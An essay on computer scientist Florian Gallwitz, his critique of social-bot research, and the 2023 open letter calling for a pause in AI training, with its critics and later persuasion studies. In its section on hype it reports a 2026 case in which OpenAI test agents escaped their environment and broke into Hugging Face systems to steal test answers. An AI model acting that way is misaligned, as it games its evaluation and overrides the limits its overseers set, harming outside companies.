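# Florian Gallwitz and the 2023 Open Letter Calling for a Pause in AI Training

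## The letter and what is known of Gallwitz's response

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter* on 29 March 2023. The signatories warned about the risks of artificial intelligence and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

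Florian Gallwitz teaches at the Nuremberg Institute of Technology, a public university in Bavaria, where he is a professor of computer science and media. *Prof. Dr. Florian Gallwitz*, a profile on the site of the Science Media Center, a German service that connects journalists with scientists, lists his field as media informatics. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a written statement on social bots for the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI, Gallwitz (2020) described his background as pattern recognition, which sorts data into classes, and natural-language dialogue systems, which converse with people. He had built such systems in academic research and for companies. In Germany he is known mainly for arguing that research on social bots, automated accounts that pose as people to influence opinion, is unsound. He published his findings on the subject as he went along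 on Twitter, under the name @FlorianGallwitz. A December 2018 tweet asking for a single real example of a social bot drew more than 80,000 views.

Searches found no statement by Gallwitz about the pause letter, and no remark of his on AI that clearly dates from after it. These were general web searches that paired his name with the letter, ChatGPT or GPT-4, and a search of recent news. It is therefore unknown whether he agreed with critics who called the letter hype, marketing for AI companies or a distraction from harms that AI already causes. The searches did not cover his posts on X (formerly Twitter), the archives of the Nuremberg press, Bavarian broadcasting or the national papers, or the list of signatories. He may have commented in any of these places.

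### What the signatories asked for

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that can write and converse because it was trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It succeeded the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had opened to the public at the end of November 2022 and which had made such programs familiar outside the field. GPT-4 was about two weeks old when the letter appeared. At a press briefing of the Science Media Center (2023) on 23 March, the moderator told journalists that GPT-4 had come out the week before and that there now seemed to be new AI announcements every week.

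Microsoft researchers who had early access to GPT-4 reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. The letter cites their work to support its premise that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The signatories asked for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, and the letter states that it is not a call to halt AI development in general.

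The signatories saw competition between laboratories as the problem. Popular Science quoted the central sentence, in which they describe laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control. A company in such a race has a reason to cut corners on safety to release its product sooner, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. The signatories therefore wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers. If the laboratories could not agree on one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

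According to the letter, as quoted in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (Spies, 2023), laboratories and independent experts would use the six-month pause to jointly write safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, and outside experts would audit how the laboratories applied them. The signatories also wanted research to shift from building ever larger models to making existing ones more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

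The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to apply. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's parameter count or how much computation its training had taken. Two days after publication, FLI suggested that the amount of computation in a training run could serve as a rough measure of a system's power, but only OpenAI knew that figure for GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and said the company would not do so for some time.

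The letter asked governments for much more than a six-month pause. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories wanted new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, which would track advanced systems and the large data centers where companies train them. They wanted ways to watermark AI-generated content and establish its origin, to guard against deepfakes (forged images, video or sound that pass for real). They also asked for rules on liability when AI causes harm, more public money for safety research, and well-funded institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption they expected. Most of these measures could have gone ahead without a pause. A reader could support them and think the moratorium pointless, or the reverse, so a comment on "the letter" does not always make clear which part it refers to.

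The letter's best-known passage is a series of four questions. Should we let machines flood our channels of information with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outsmart and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? A German news report, *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen*, treated the last question as the climax of the appeal and put it in the opening lines. The signatories gave no probabilities for these outcomes, but argued that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters and that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

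The letter asks four very different kinds of question. Language models could already produce propaganda in March 2023, and the dispute was about its scale and effect. The question about minds that might replace humanity was conjecture about systems nobody had built. Only the propaganda question relates to the field Gallwitz was already known for.

### Who signed

The first signatories included both business leaders and researchers. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari got most of the headlines. The Decoder, a German news site on AI, highlighted scientists including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley. It also named Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models who thought them overrated, three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind, and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of Stability AI,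 which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Fortune and Popular Science both counted more than 1,100 names on the letter on the day of its publication. By 3 April there were about 3,000, according to *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), an interview from the Technical University of Munich. The total later passed 20,000, and one signatory's blog post, *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), put it at 30,000 on 5 May.

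People signed for different reasons, as the same blogger remarked. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher working in Germany, told the Humboldt Foundation, which funds his professorship, that he wanted the pause used to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation they need (*Europe must invest in AI*). Ute Schmid, professor of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg, signed although she did not believe a pause was achievable. Motives were unclear enough that Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signatories about theirs for *Why They're Worried*. So even if Gallwitz's name were on the list, it would show that he backed the appeal in some sense, but little about which of its claims he believed.

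### Where a statement by Gallwitz might be expected

Schmid's remarks come from a full-page article of 24 April 2023 in the *Nürnberger Nachrichten*, a Nuremberg daily. Alexander Jungkunz asked researchers from the region about the letter and about the spread of fake news through AI. He quotes Schmid and Peter Dabrock, a theologian and ethicist at the University of Erlangen, both of whom expected language models to bring a flood of disinformation. Gallwitz does not appear in the article, though as an expert on bots and dialogue systems at a Nuremberg university he would have been an obvious person to ask. His absence is weak evidence of anything, since a reporter filling one page needs only two or three sources and nothing indicates whether Jungkunz tried to reach him.

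The closest thing to a comment from that period is an interview about ChatGPT in The Decoder's *Is ChatGPT making the social bot dystopia a reality?* The article is undated, but its contents place it around the end of 2022. It describes 2016 as six years ago, ChatGPT as new, and Musk's purchase of Twitter, completed in October 2022, as recent. It doesn't mention GPT-4 or the pause letter, which was published some months later.

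Gallwitz conceded there that ChatGPT, and to a limited extent GPT-3, had made it possible for the first time to automatically generate freely worded tweets on current topics, and even largely sensible replies to other users. A programmer could connect OpenAI's interface to Twitter's to create a bot that joined conversations by itself. But he argued that such a bot would attract little attention, because reach on Twitter depends on wit, originality, provocation and novelty, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to produce predictable and often long-winded sequences of words. He also said that existing tools could recognize ChatGPT's text quite reliably. He therefore did not expect ChatGPT or similar tools to become the basis of political manipulation on Twitter "in the foreseeable future".

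This bears on the question about propaganda that the letter later raised, but Gallwitz's claim was much narrower. He was talking about text on one platform and whether automated accounts could win an audience there. Schmid and Dabrock had a broader worry, which included forged pictures and video and did not depend on bots, since a person can ask a language model for propaganda and post the result by hand. Gallwitz did not discuss jobs, nonhuman minds or the loss of control in the interview.

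He had also changed his assessment of the technology before. In February 2020 he told the parliamentary commission that the chatbots of the day were far from capable of a meaningful political discussion. Less than three years later he accepted that a program could write largely sensible replies on current topics. His view of whether such software would sway anyone stayed the same. GPT-4 came out a few months later and may or may not have changed his mind again.

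In his work on social bots, Gallwitz posted on Twitter as things came up, alongside press articles and interviews, so his known habits don't suggest that he would have kept quiet about the letter. A general web search is likely to miss a short Twitter post. The first places to check for a response are the posts from @FlorianGallwitz in late March and April 2023 and FLI's list of signatories.

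## What Gallwitz said about AI before the letter

Gallwitz set out his views on AI most fully in the ten-page statement he wrote for the Bundestag's commission in February 2020. The commission had asked him ten questions about social bots, so most of the text is about the research on them. He discussed AI when explaining why so many people believed that research, which he attributed partly to unrealistic ideas of what "so-called artificial intelligence" could do.

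### The case against social bot research

Gallwitz took up the subject in December 2018, when German media reported that social bots had sent 28 percent of the tweets about the UN migration pact. The figure came from an unpublished study by Botswatch, a Berlin company. According to DW's *Germany mulls social media bot crackdown* (2018), Ralph Brinkhaus, the conservatives' leader in the Bundestag, said such campaigns had "monstrous power". Both governing parties, also according to DW, were considering rules requiring platforms to label bot accounts.

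Gallwitz had built dialogue systems and doubted that so many programs could pass for people. He asked Botswatch to name one of its bots. The company declined, citing data privacy, according to *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a June 2019 newspaper article by Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, a data journalist who had been criticizing bot research since 2017. Gallwitz also asked academics who had reported large numbers of bots, and says none could give him an example.

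Gallwitz used a definition from the Bundestag's office of technology assessment, under which a social bot must pose as a person to influence opinion and must also interact with users automatically. He counted even a primitive program that only retweets or likes posts containing certain keywords. But he did not count a network of about 70 fake accounts praising homeopathy, which BuzzFeed had uncovered in 2018. One person apparently ran them, perhaps with some automation, but they did not interact automatically with real users. He also accepted that Twitter still had many commercial spam accounts, some of them probably highly automated. So when he told the commission that social bots did not exist on Twitter, he meant only bots that met this definition and was not ruling out other kinds of fake accounts.

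Gallwitz argued that researchers identified bots by signs that also fit many human users. A common rule, popularized by the Oxford professor Philip Howard, counted any account with more than 50 tweets a day as a bot. Gallwitz pointed out that a member of the Bundestag and a well-known television meteorologist regularly tweeted more than that. The London *Times* had reported an "army" of bots based on eight-digit numbers at the end of account names, but Twitter itself added such numbers to most new accounts. When many new accounts appeared during the fall of Evo Morales in Bolivia, observers blamed bots, although Morales's opponents had been sharing instructions on Facebook for opening a Twitter account.

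Most of the newer studies relied on Botometer, a tool that scores how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. Its developers trained it on accounts that people had labeled "bot" or "human". Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) note in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that the largest group of "bots" consisted of spam and advertising accounts from 2009 and 2010, and that the researchers who collected them had never claimed they were automated. Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts whose owners were known with certainty. In April 2018 it classified 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4 percent, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. In 2019 it still flagged 60 of 515 accounts of Bundestag members and 7 of 68 accounts of Nobel laureates.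 It also missed real bots, such as an account that had tweeted the chimes of Big Ben for ten years.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) confirmed the problem in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, concluding that most studies using the tool would unknowingly count many humans as bots, and bots as humans.

Gallwitz and Kreil added a theoretical objection. Suppose a classifier sees an account with features *x*, such as its age and how often it tweets. To make as few errors as possible, it should call the account a bot only if

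p(bot) · p(*x* | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) · p(*x* | human)

Here p(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, and p(*x* | bot) is the probability that a bot has those features. Anyone who uses the classifier to measure the share of bots must therefore first assume a value for it. Botometer's ordinary score was based on an assumed share of about 50 percent, and an alternative score on 15 percent. The assumption matters because the features of bots and people overlap a great deal. This overlap also means that a researcher could get almost any result by moving the cut-off.

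This is a sound objection to only counting flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil went further and saw little hope that such tools could be of any value for estimating how common bots are. That is too strong, because a researcher can check samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts by hand, measure how often the tool errs in each direction, and correct the estimate.

### The replication

In *Social Bots in Election Campaigns* (2019), Keller and Klinger studied the Twitter followers of seven German parties around the 2017 election and reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1 percent before the campaign to 9.9 percent during it, which would mean about 83,000 bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil asked for examples, Keller sent four, all of them accounts of German businesses that had nothing to do with politics.

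Gallwitz and Kreil could not get the original data, so they repeated the study in May 2019. They downloaded the parties' followers and found 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once. At Keller and Klinger's cut-off of 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, Botometer flagged 270,572 of these accounts as bots, or 51.8 percent. At the more usual cut-off of 2.5, it would have flagged 67 percent. They saw no sign that the parties' following had changed much in 20 months, yet the apparent share of bots was five times as high as in the original study.

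They sorted the flagged accounts by score and picked every 2,500th, which gave them 109. They checked each account's tweet timing, the software that had sent its tweets and its exchanges with other users. They judged that none of the 109 was a bot in any meaningful sense. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. One belonged to a local branch of the Christian Democrats that often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter, and six had sent at least one tweet through a mobile game.

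As many as 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged accounts could still have been bots, even though the sample of 109 turned up none. At that rate, 2.7 percent, a sample of 109 would miss every bot about one time in twenty. But the result makes it extremely unlikely that Botometer had found bots on the scale Keller and Klinger reported. If 9.9 percent of the followers had been bots and Botometer had flagged them all, almost one flagged account in five would have been a bot, and the chance of drawing 109 without a single bot would have been about one in ten billion.

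Gallwitz and Kreil did not check the 251,419 accounts that Botometer had classified as human. They still concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots following the parties was zero, assuming that Botometer does no worse than a random number generator. Their own tests cast doubt on that assumption, because Botometer flagged only about 39 percent of the harmless bots in one public collection, a lower rate than among the party followers. The result also depends on the judgment of two people who already doubted that social bots existed. They would have missed a bot that conversed like a person, so their check relies on Gallwitz's view that nobody could build one in 2019.

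They had better material for a second check, because a researcher who had studied vaccine tweets gave them his list of 197,971 supposed bots. They selected 132, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, they found 116 with no signs of automation, many of them doctors and scientists tweeting under their own names. At least two were listed because they had retweeted an appeal containing the word "vaccinations" that sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. Five accounts were automated to some degree, including a feed of Dutch research jobs, but none spread criticism of vaccines. The 11 missing accounts leave a real gap, since they would include any selected account that Twitter had removed for manipulation.

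### The reply from bot researchers

Gallwitz and Kreil first wrote up their work as an academic preprint, *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, which a bibliography from NFDI4Culture (2023), a German research-data consortium, dates to 28 March 2021. Gallwitz gave a talk under the same title that December, and in his abstract (2021) he described the field's methods as "ridiculous, pseudoscientific". In the 2020 statement he had already compared belief in social bots to the chemtrail conspiracy theory and written that at least some publications showed strong signs of deliberate deception. He offered little evidence for this beyond the researchers' failure to name bots and his impression that they knew their "bots" were people.

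Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) answered in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Two of the six authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, had worked on Botometer. The paper defines a social bot as any account that is wholly or partly automated, whether or not it deceives anyone. By that definition, the Big Ben account is a social bot and Gallwitz's claim that none exist is false. Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged a detector by a definition it was not built for and changed their labeling rules within a single study. They say Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, and treated suspended accounts as human in one analysis but ignored them in another.

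The definition matters less to the replication than this suggests. Even if the party branch, the six accounts that had tweeted through games and another that Gallwitz and Kreil named for posting Instagram links all count as partly automated, that is eight of 109 flagged accounts, and more than nine in ten would still be ordinary people.

Cresci and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector and then declared a whole field "fundamentally flawed". Other detectors look for groups of accounts that act in coordination, and the replication did not test those. Cresci and colleagues also list cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots. But they concede that the field suffers from hyped results, that bot detection is nowhere near solved, and that there is no scientific consensus on whether bots influence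 anyone, which was the question that mattered most to politicians.

The dispute over social bots continues. Ng and Carley (2025), in *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics*, attribute 20 percent of social media chatter about global events to bots. The *Glossary Entry on "Social Bots"* (2025) from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, cites findings ranging from bots producing a quarter of all election posts to no bots at all, and says researchers still have no common definition of a social bot.

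### What he said about machine conversation

In the 2020 statement, Gallwitz wrote that people wildly overestimated the state of the art in conversation between humans and machines. This was the closest he came before the letter to objecting that talk about AI is hype, but he was criticizing what people believed about the programs of 2020 and made no forecast.

Drawing on his own work, Gallwitz said that companies building customer-service chatbots had to write much of the dialogue by hand and test it repeatedly on users, even for a narrow task such as taking down a flight number. He said machine learning hardly helped. A bot built this way has a fixed stock of responses and cannot react sensibly once the conversation leaves its subject. Extending it to new subjects takes enormous effort, and by the time the developers had prepared it for a political controversy, Twitter users would have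 moved on. The year before, he and Kreil had remarked that even making an appointment was difficult for chatbots.

Gallwitz's main example was Mitsuku, which had won an award as the world's best chatbot in each of the previous five years. Its programmer had spent 13 years on it and written 350,000 lines of code. According to Gallwitz, people could usually tell it was a bot as soon as they asked it a question of any depth, and it was made for harmless small talk, not political debate. He added that Twitter could easily detect large numbers of such bots, because they would soon repeat themselves word for word. The Zurich professor Dirk Helbing had suggested that intelligence services might have far better technology than anyone knew of. Gallwitz thought this did not deserve serious discussion.

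This was a fair description of chatbots like Mitsuku, but a different method was already overtaking them. In January 2020, a few weeks before he wrote, Google researchers published *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which described Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters. They had trained it on 40 billion words of social media conversation instead of writing its dialogue by hand. They asked judges whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had just said, and averaged the two percentages. Humans scored 86 percent, Meena 79 and Mitsuku about 56. The comparison is rough, because different groups of people chatted with the two programs, and casual chat is much easier than political argument. Still, Gallwitz did not mention Meena, which had learned from data and scored far higher than his best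 example in the kind of open conversation where he said machine learning hardly helped.

### How the claims have held up

Better language models don't make the studies Gallwitz criticized any more valid, because the accounts Botometer mistook for bots in 2019 belonged to real people. But he had already revised his estimate of what the technology could do by the end of 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and experiments since then have shown how far the technology has advanced.

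Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes. Some accounts used invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one claimed to have survived a sexual assault, another to counsel trauma patients, and a third to be a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement.

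These accounts come very close to what Gallwitz had been asking to see since 2018. They posed as people and tried to change opinions, and the process was automatic except that a researcher read each comment before it was posted. *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the team's extended abstract, reports that no user of the forum ever raised a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Gallwitz's remedy of searching for repeated wording would not have helped much either, since a language model writes a new text each time.

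The team also report that 17 percent of comments written from the post alone earned a delta, compared with 3 percent of human comments. The rate was 18 percent when a model had first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. These figures need some caution because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but kept only 478 observations, leaving out posts that users later deleted. The human rate also includes hasty replies, although the team found that the AI comments did better than at least 96 percent of the forum's experienced debaters. A false life story may also persuade people when the argument alone would not. The university stood by its approval of the project but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing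 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the results would not be published, so other researchers may never get to examine the full study.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points toward the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. In one experiment, 36 to 42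 percent of the effect remained a month later.

A meaningful political discussion with a machine, which Gallwitz had called far from reality in 2020, was thus routine five years later. It also did not require the resources of an intelligence service. Hackenburg and colleagues paired Llama 3.1-8B, a small, freely available model, with a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024.

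Part of what he said about exaggerated fears holds up better. Personal information added less than half a point to persuasion on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each individual. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One OpenAI model's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when the researchers told it to argue with information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Views of candidates may also be harder to shift than views on issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

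Gallwitz's other argument was about attention, and these experiments hardly test it. He made his point about wit and reach on Twitter in 2020, before he applied it to ChatGPT, and added that a program posting dull messages at high speed would lose followers. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and people on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so the machines didn't have to win an audience in either case. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations with an AI outside a survey. The best evidence against Gallwitz here is a detail from the Zurich experiment, where the team's accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, from users who didn't know a machine had written the comments.

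## Hype, marketing and distraction as objections to the letter

Critics of the pause letter raised three objections in 2023, often together. The hype objection is that the letter overstates what AI systems can do or soon will do. The marketing objection is that it serves the commercial interests of AI companies or signatories, intentionally or not. The distraction objection is that it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Gallwitz is not on record as raising any of them.

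Each of these objections can be true while the others are false. A researcher can sincerely fear a catastrophe and be wrong about how near it is. A company can accurately describe a danger in its product and win customers by doing so. A correct warning about the future can still take up time that a parliament needs for other problems. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the letter's questions about nonhuman minds "ridiculous", according to Techdirt, but he also called the long-term concerns valid and complained that people kept using them to divert attention from present harms.

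### Hype

Georg Rehm is a principal researcher at DFKI, the German research center for artificial intelligence. The day after the letter appeared, Rehm (2023) told a mailing list of web researchers that it was "nothing but hype". He gave no argument of his own but pointed readers to an article in which Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, urged policymakers not to be distracted by AI hype.

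Bender explained her reasoning a few days later in an interview for Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023). A language model only predicts words, but people who read fluent text imagine a mind behind it that understands the words. On this view, the signatories made the same mistake when they wrote of "powerful digital minds". Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes Bender as writing on Twitter that nobody had built a digital mind or was building one.

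Bender also had a particular reason to object, because the first work the letter cites is a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", that she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. In a joint statement, reported in the Fox Business article *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

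Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made a different argument, which does not depend on whether a program has a mind. The signatories had relied on OpenAI's own report for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and much of the excitement about GPT-4 came from its results on the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that a test designed for people reveals little about how useful a program is in real work.

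The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), two days after publishing the letter. It repeated that AI could already compete with people at a wide variety of tasks, and added that no law of nature prevented the building of systems that could match the best humans at almost anything. It conceded that it might be wrong about this, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

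Calling the letter "hype" conflates two of its claims, that AI systems were becoming as capable as people and that their makers might lose control of them. A case from 2026 is relevant to both. OpenAI was testing agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of cybersecurity problems. According to Fortune (2026), the agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

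Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is skilled work for a person. AI is also speeding up AI companies' own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of this to help from the AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

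Kapoor and Narayanan may have been right that exam scores overstated GPT-4's abilities in March 2023. But the signatories asked for a pause on training its successors, and the hype objection looks much weaker now when applied to those models. Bender's version has a further weakness because it concerns what a language model is, and a program that understands nothing can still be dangerous if it can, for example, break into a company's servers.

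The evidence on control is more modest. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, and Hugging Face detected and contained it days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own test. That fits the signatories' statement that not even the makers could reliably control such systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. Kahn (2026) puts the pause at two weeks. Still, the agents were trying to get a better test score, and the company they attacked stopped them. This is far from losing control of civilization, and a single incident can't show how likely such a breach is to lead to that.

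Kapoor and Narayanan also deserve some credit for writing in 2023 that progress no longer came mainly from making models bigger, and that new capabilities and risks would arise as developers connected models to other software and the internet. The Hugging Face case was a failure of this kind, though it also needed a much more capable model than GPT-4.

### Marketing

Bender called talk of AI taking over the world "a large distraction and a sales technique". Warning that a product might end the world implies that the company behind it has built something extraordinarily powerful. Kapoor and Narayanan used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticizes. They added that fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had cited this fear as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4, and outside researchers cannot easily find security problems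 in a closed model.

Advertisers do not normally ask governments to forbid their next product, which counts against reading the letter as marketing. The signatories wanted laboratories to stop training stronger models, and OpenAI, which had the strongest, stood to lose most. But Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on more powerful models, because competition was too intense. If nobody expected a pause, a company could have enjoyed the publicity without much fear of one.

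Whether the letter worked as marketing is a separate question. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The regulation argument fits the letter poorly, since its signatories asked for new authorities to oversee AI. On investment, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and that the rush of investment then made others worry about the risks.

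Another version of the objection was that a pause would benefit OpenAI's rivals. In March 2023, Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would freeze OpenAI's product while other companies caught up, including several that employed signatories. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to FLI, drew the most suspicion. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark called this suspicion "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. FLI staff had written it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign.

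Musk registered an AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the month the letter appeared, and announced it that July. A pause on the most advanced models benefits newcomers most, and the proposed limit would not have affected xAI until it had a model better than GPT-4. This is a clear conflict of interest, but it concerns one signatory among thousands and does not affect whether the warning was correct.

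In 2026 the companies themselves began to ask for limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Ya Libnan's reprint of the column (2026) gives the details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and wanted laboratories to prove their safeguards before each new step.

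David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for example through rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks had already asked in September why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The laboratories answer, as the signatories did in 2023, that less cautious rivals would overtake them.

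The charge of capture is plausible for some of Amodei's proposals and weak for others. Compulsory audits burden small companies more than large ones, but a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor would mostly hurt the leaders, who have the best models to build with.

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. A company that only wanted attention could have got it with a smaller sacrifice.

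Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public in the largest initial public offering on record. ABC News gives no reason for the rise, and one day of trading proves little, but it is hard to argue that warnings are bad for business. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so his position differs from that of the 2023 signatories.

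Others doubt Anthropic's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that when the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the company's talk of safety as part of a strategy that strengthens its market position. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

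The marketing objection is thus stronger against the companies' 2026 appeals than against the letter, which came from a nonprofit and which OpenAI's chief executive criticized. Even in 2026 the objection concerns only motives, and the agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of whether any company's share price benefited from the story.

### Distraction

Within a week, Urs Gasser, who studies the governance of technology at the Technical University of Munich, told the university that the letter deflected attention in three ways. He said that talk of artificial general intelligence hindered careful discussion of the products then entering the market, and that the focus on GPT-4's successors obscured the misinformation and bias that ChatGPT was already spreading. The call for a moratorium, he said, also drew attention away from tools that were ready for use, such as a 70-page US government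 guide to finding and managing bias in AI systems.

Gasser did not dismiss the letter as hype. He agreed that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable and harmless. He objected to the pause because nobody could enforce it worldwide and six months was too short to put the proposed rules in place. He preferred bans on some uses, such as autonomous weapons, and risk management from development to everyday use, which the EU was then writing into its AI Act.

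Kapoor and Narayanan gave more concrete examples of what the signatories had passed over. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. Users had already tricked almost every chatbot into revealing confidential details. They also said that the hard part of propaganda was spreading it, not writing it. Gallwitz had made a similar point a few months earlier, but about Twitter bots rather than the letter.

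Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Reuters that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

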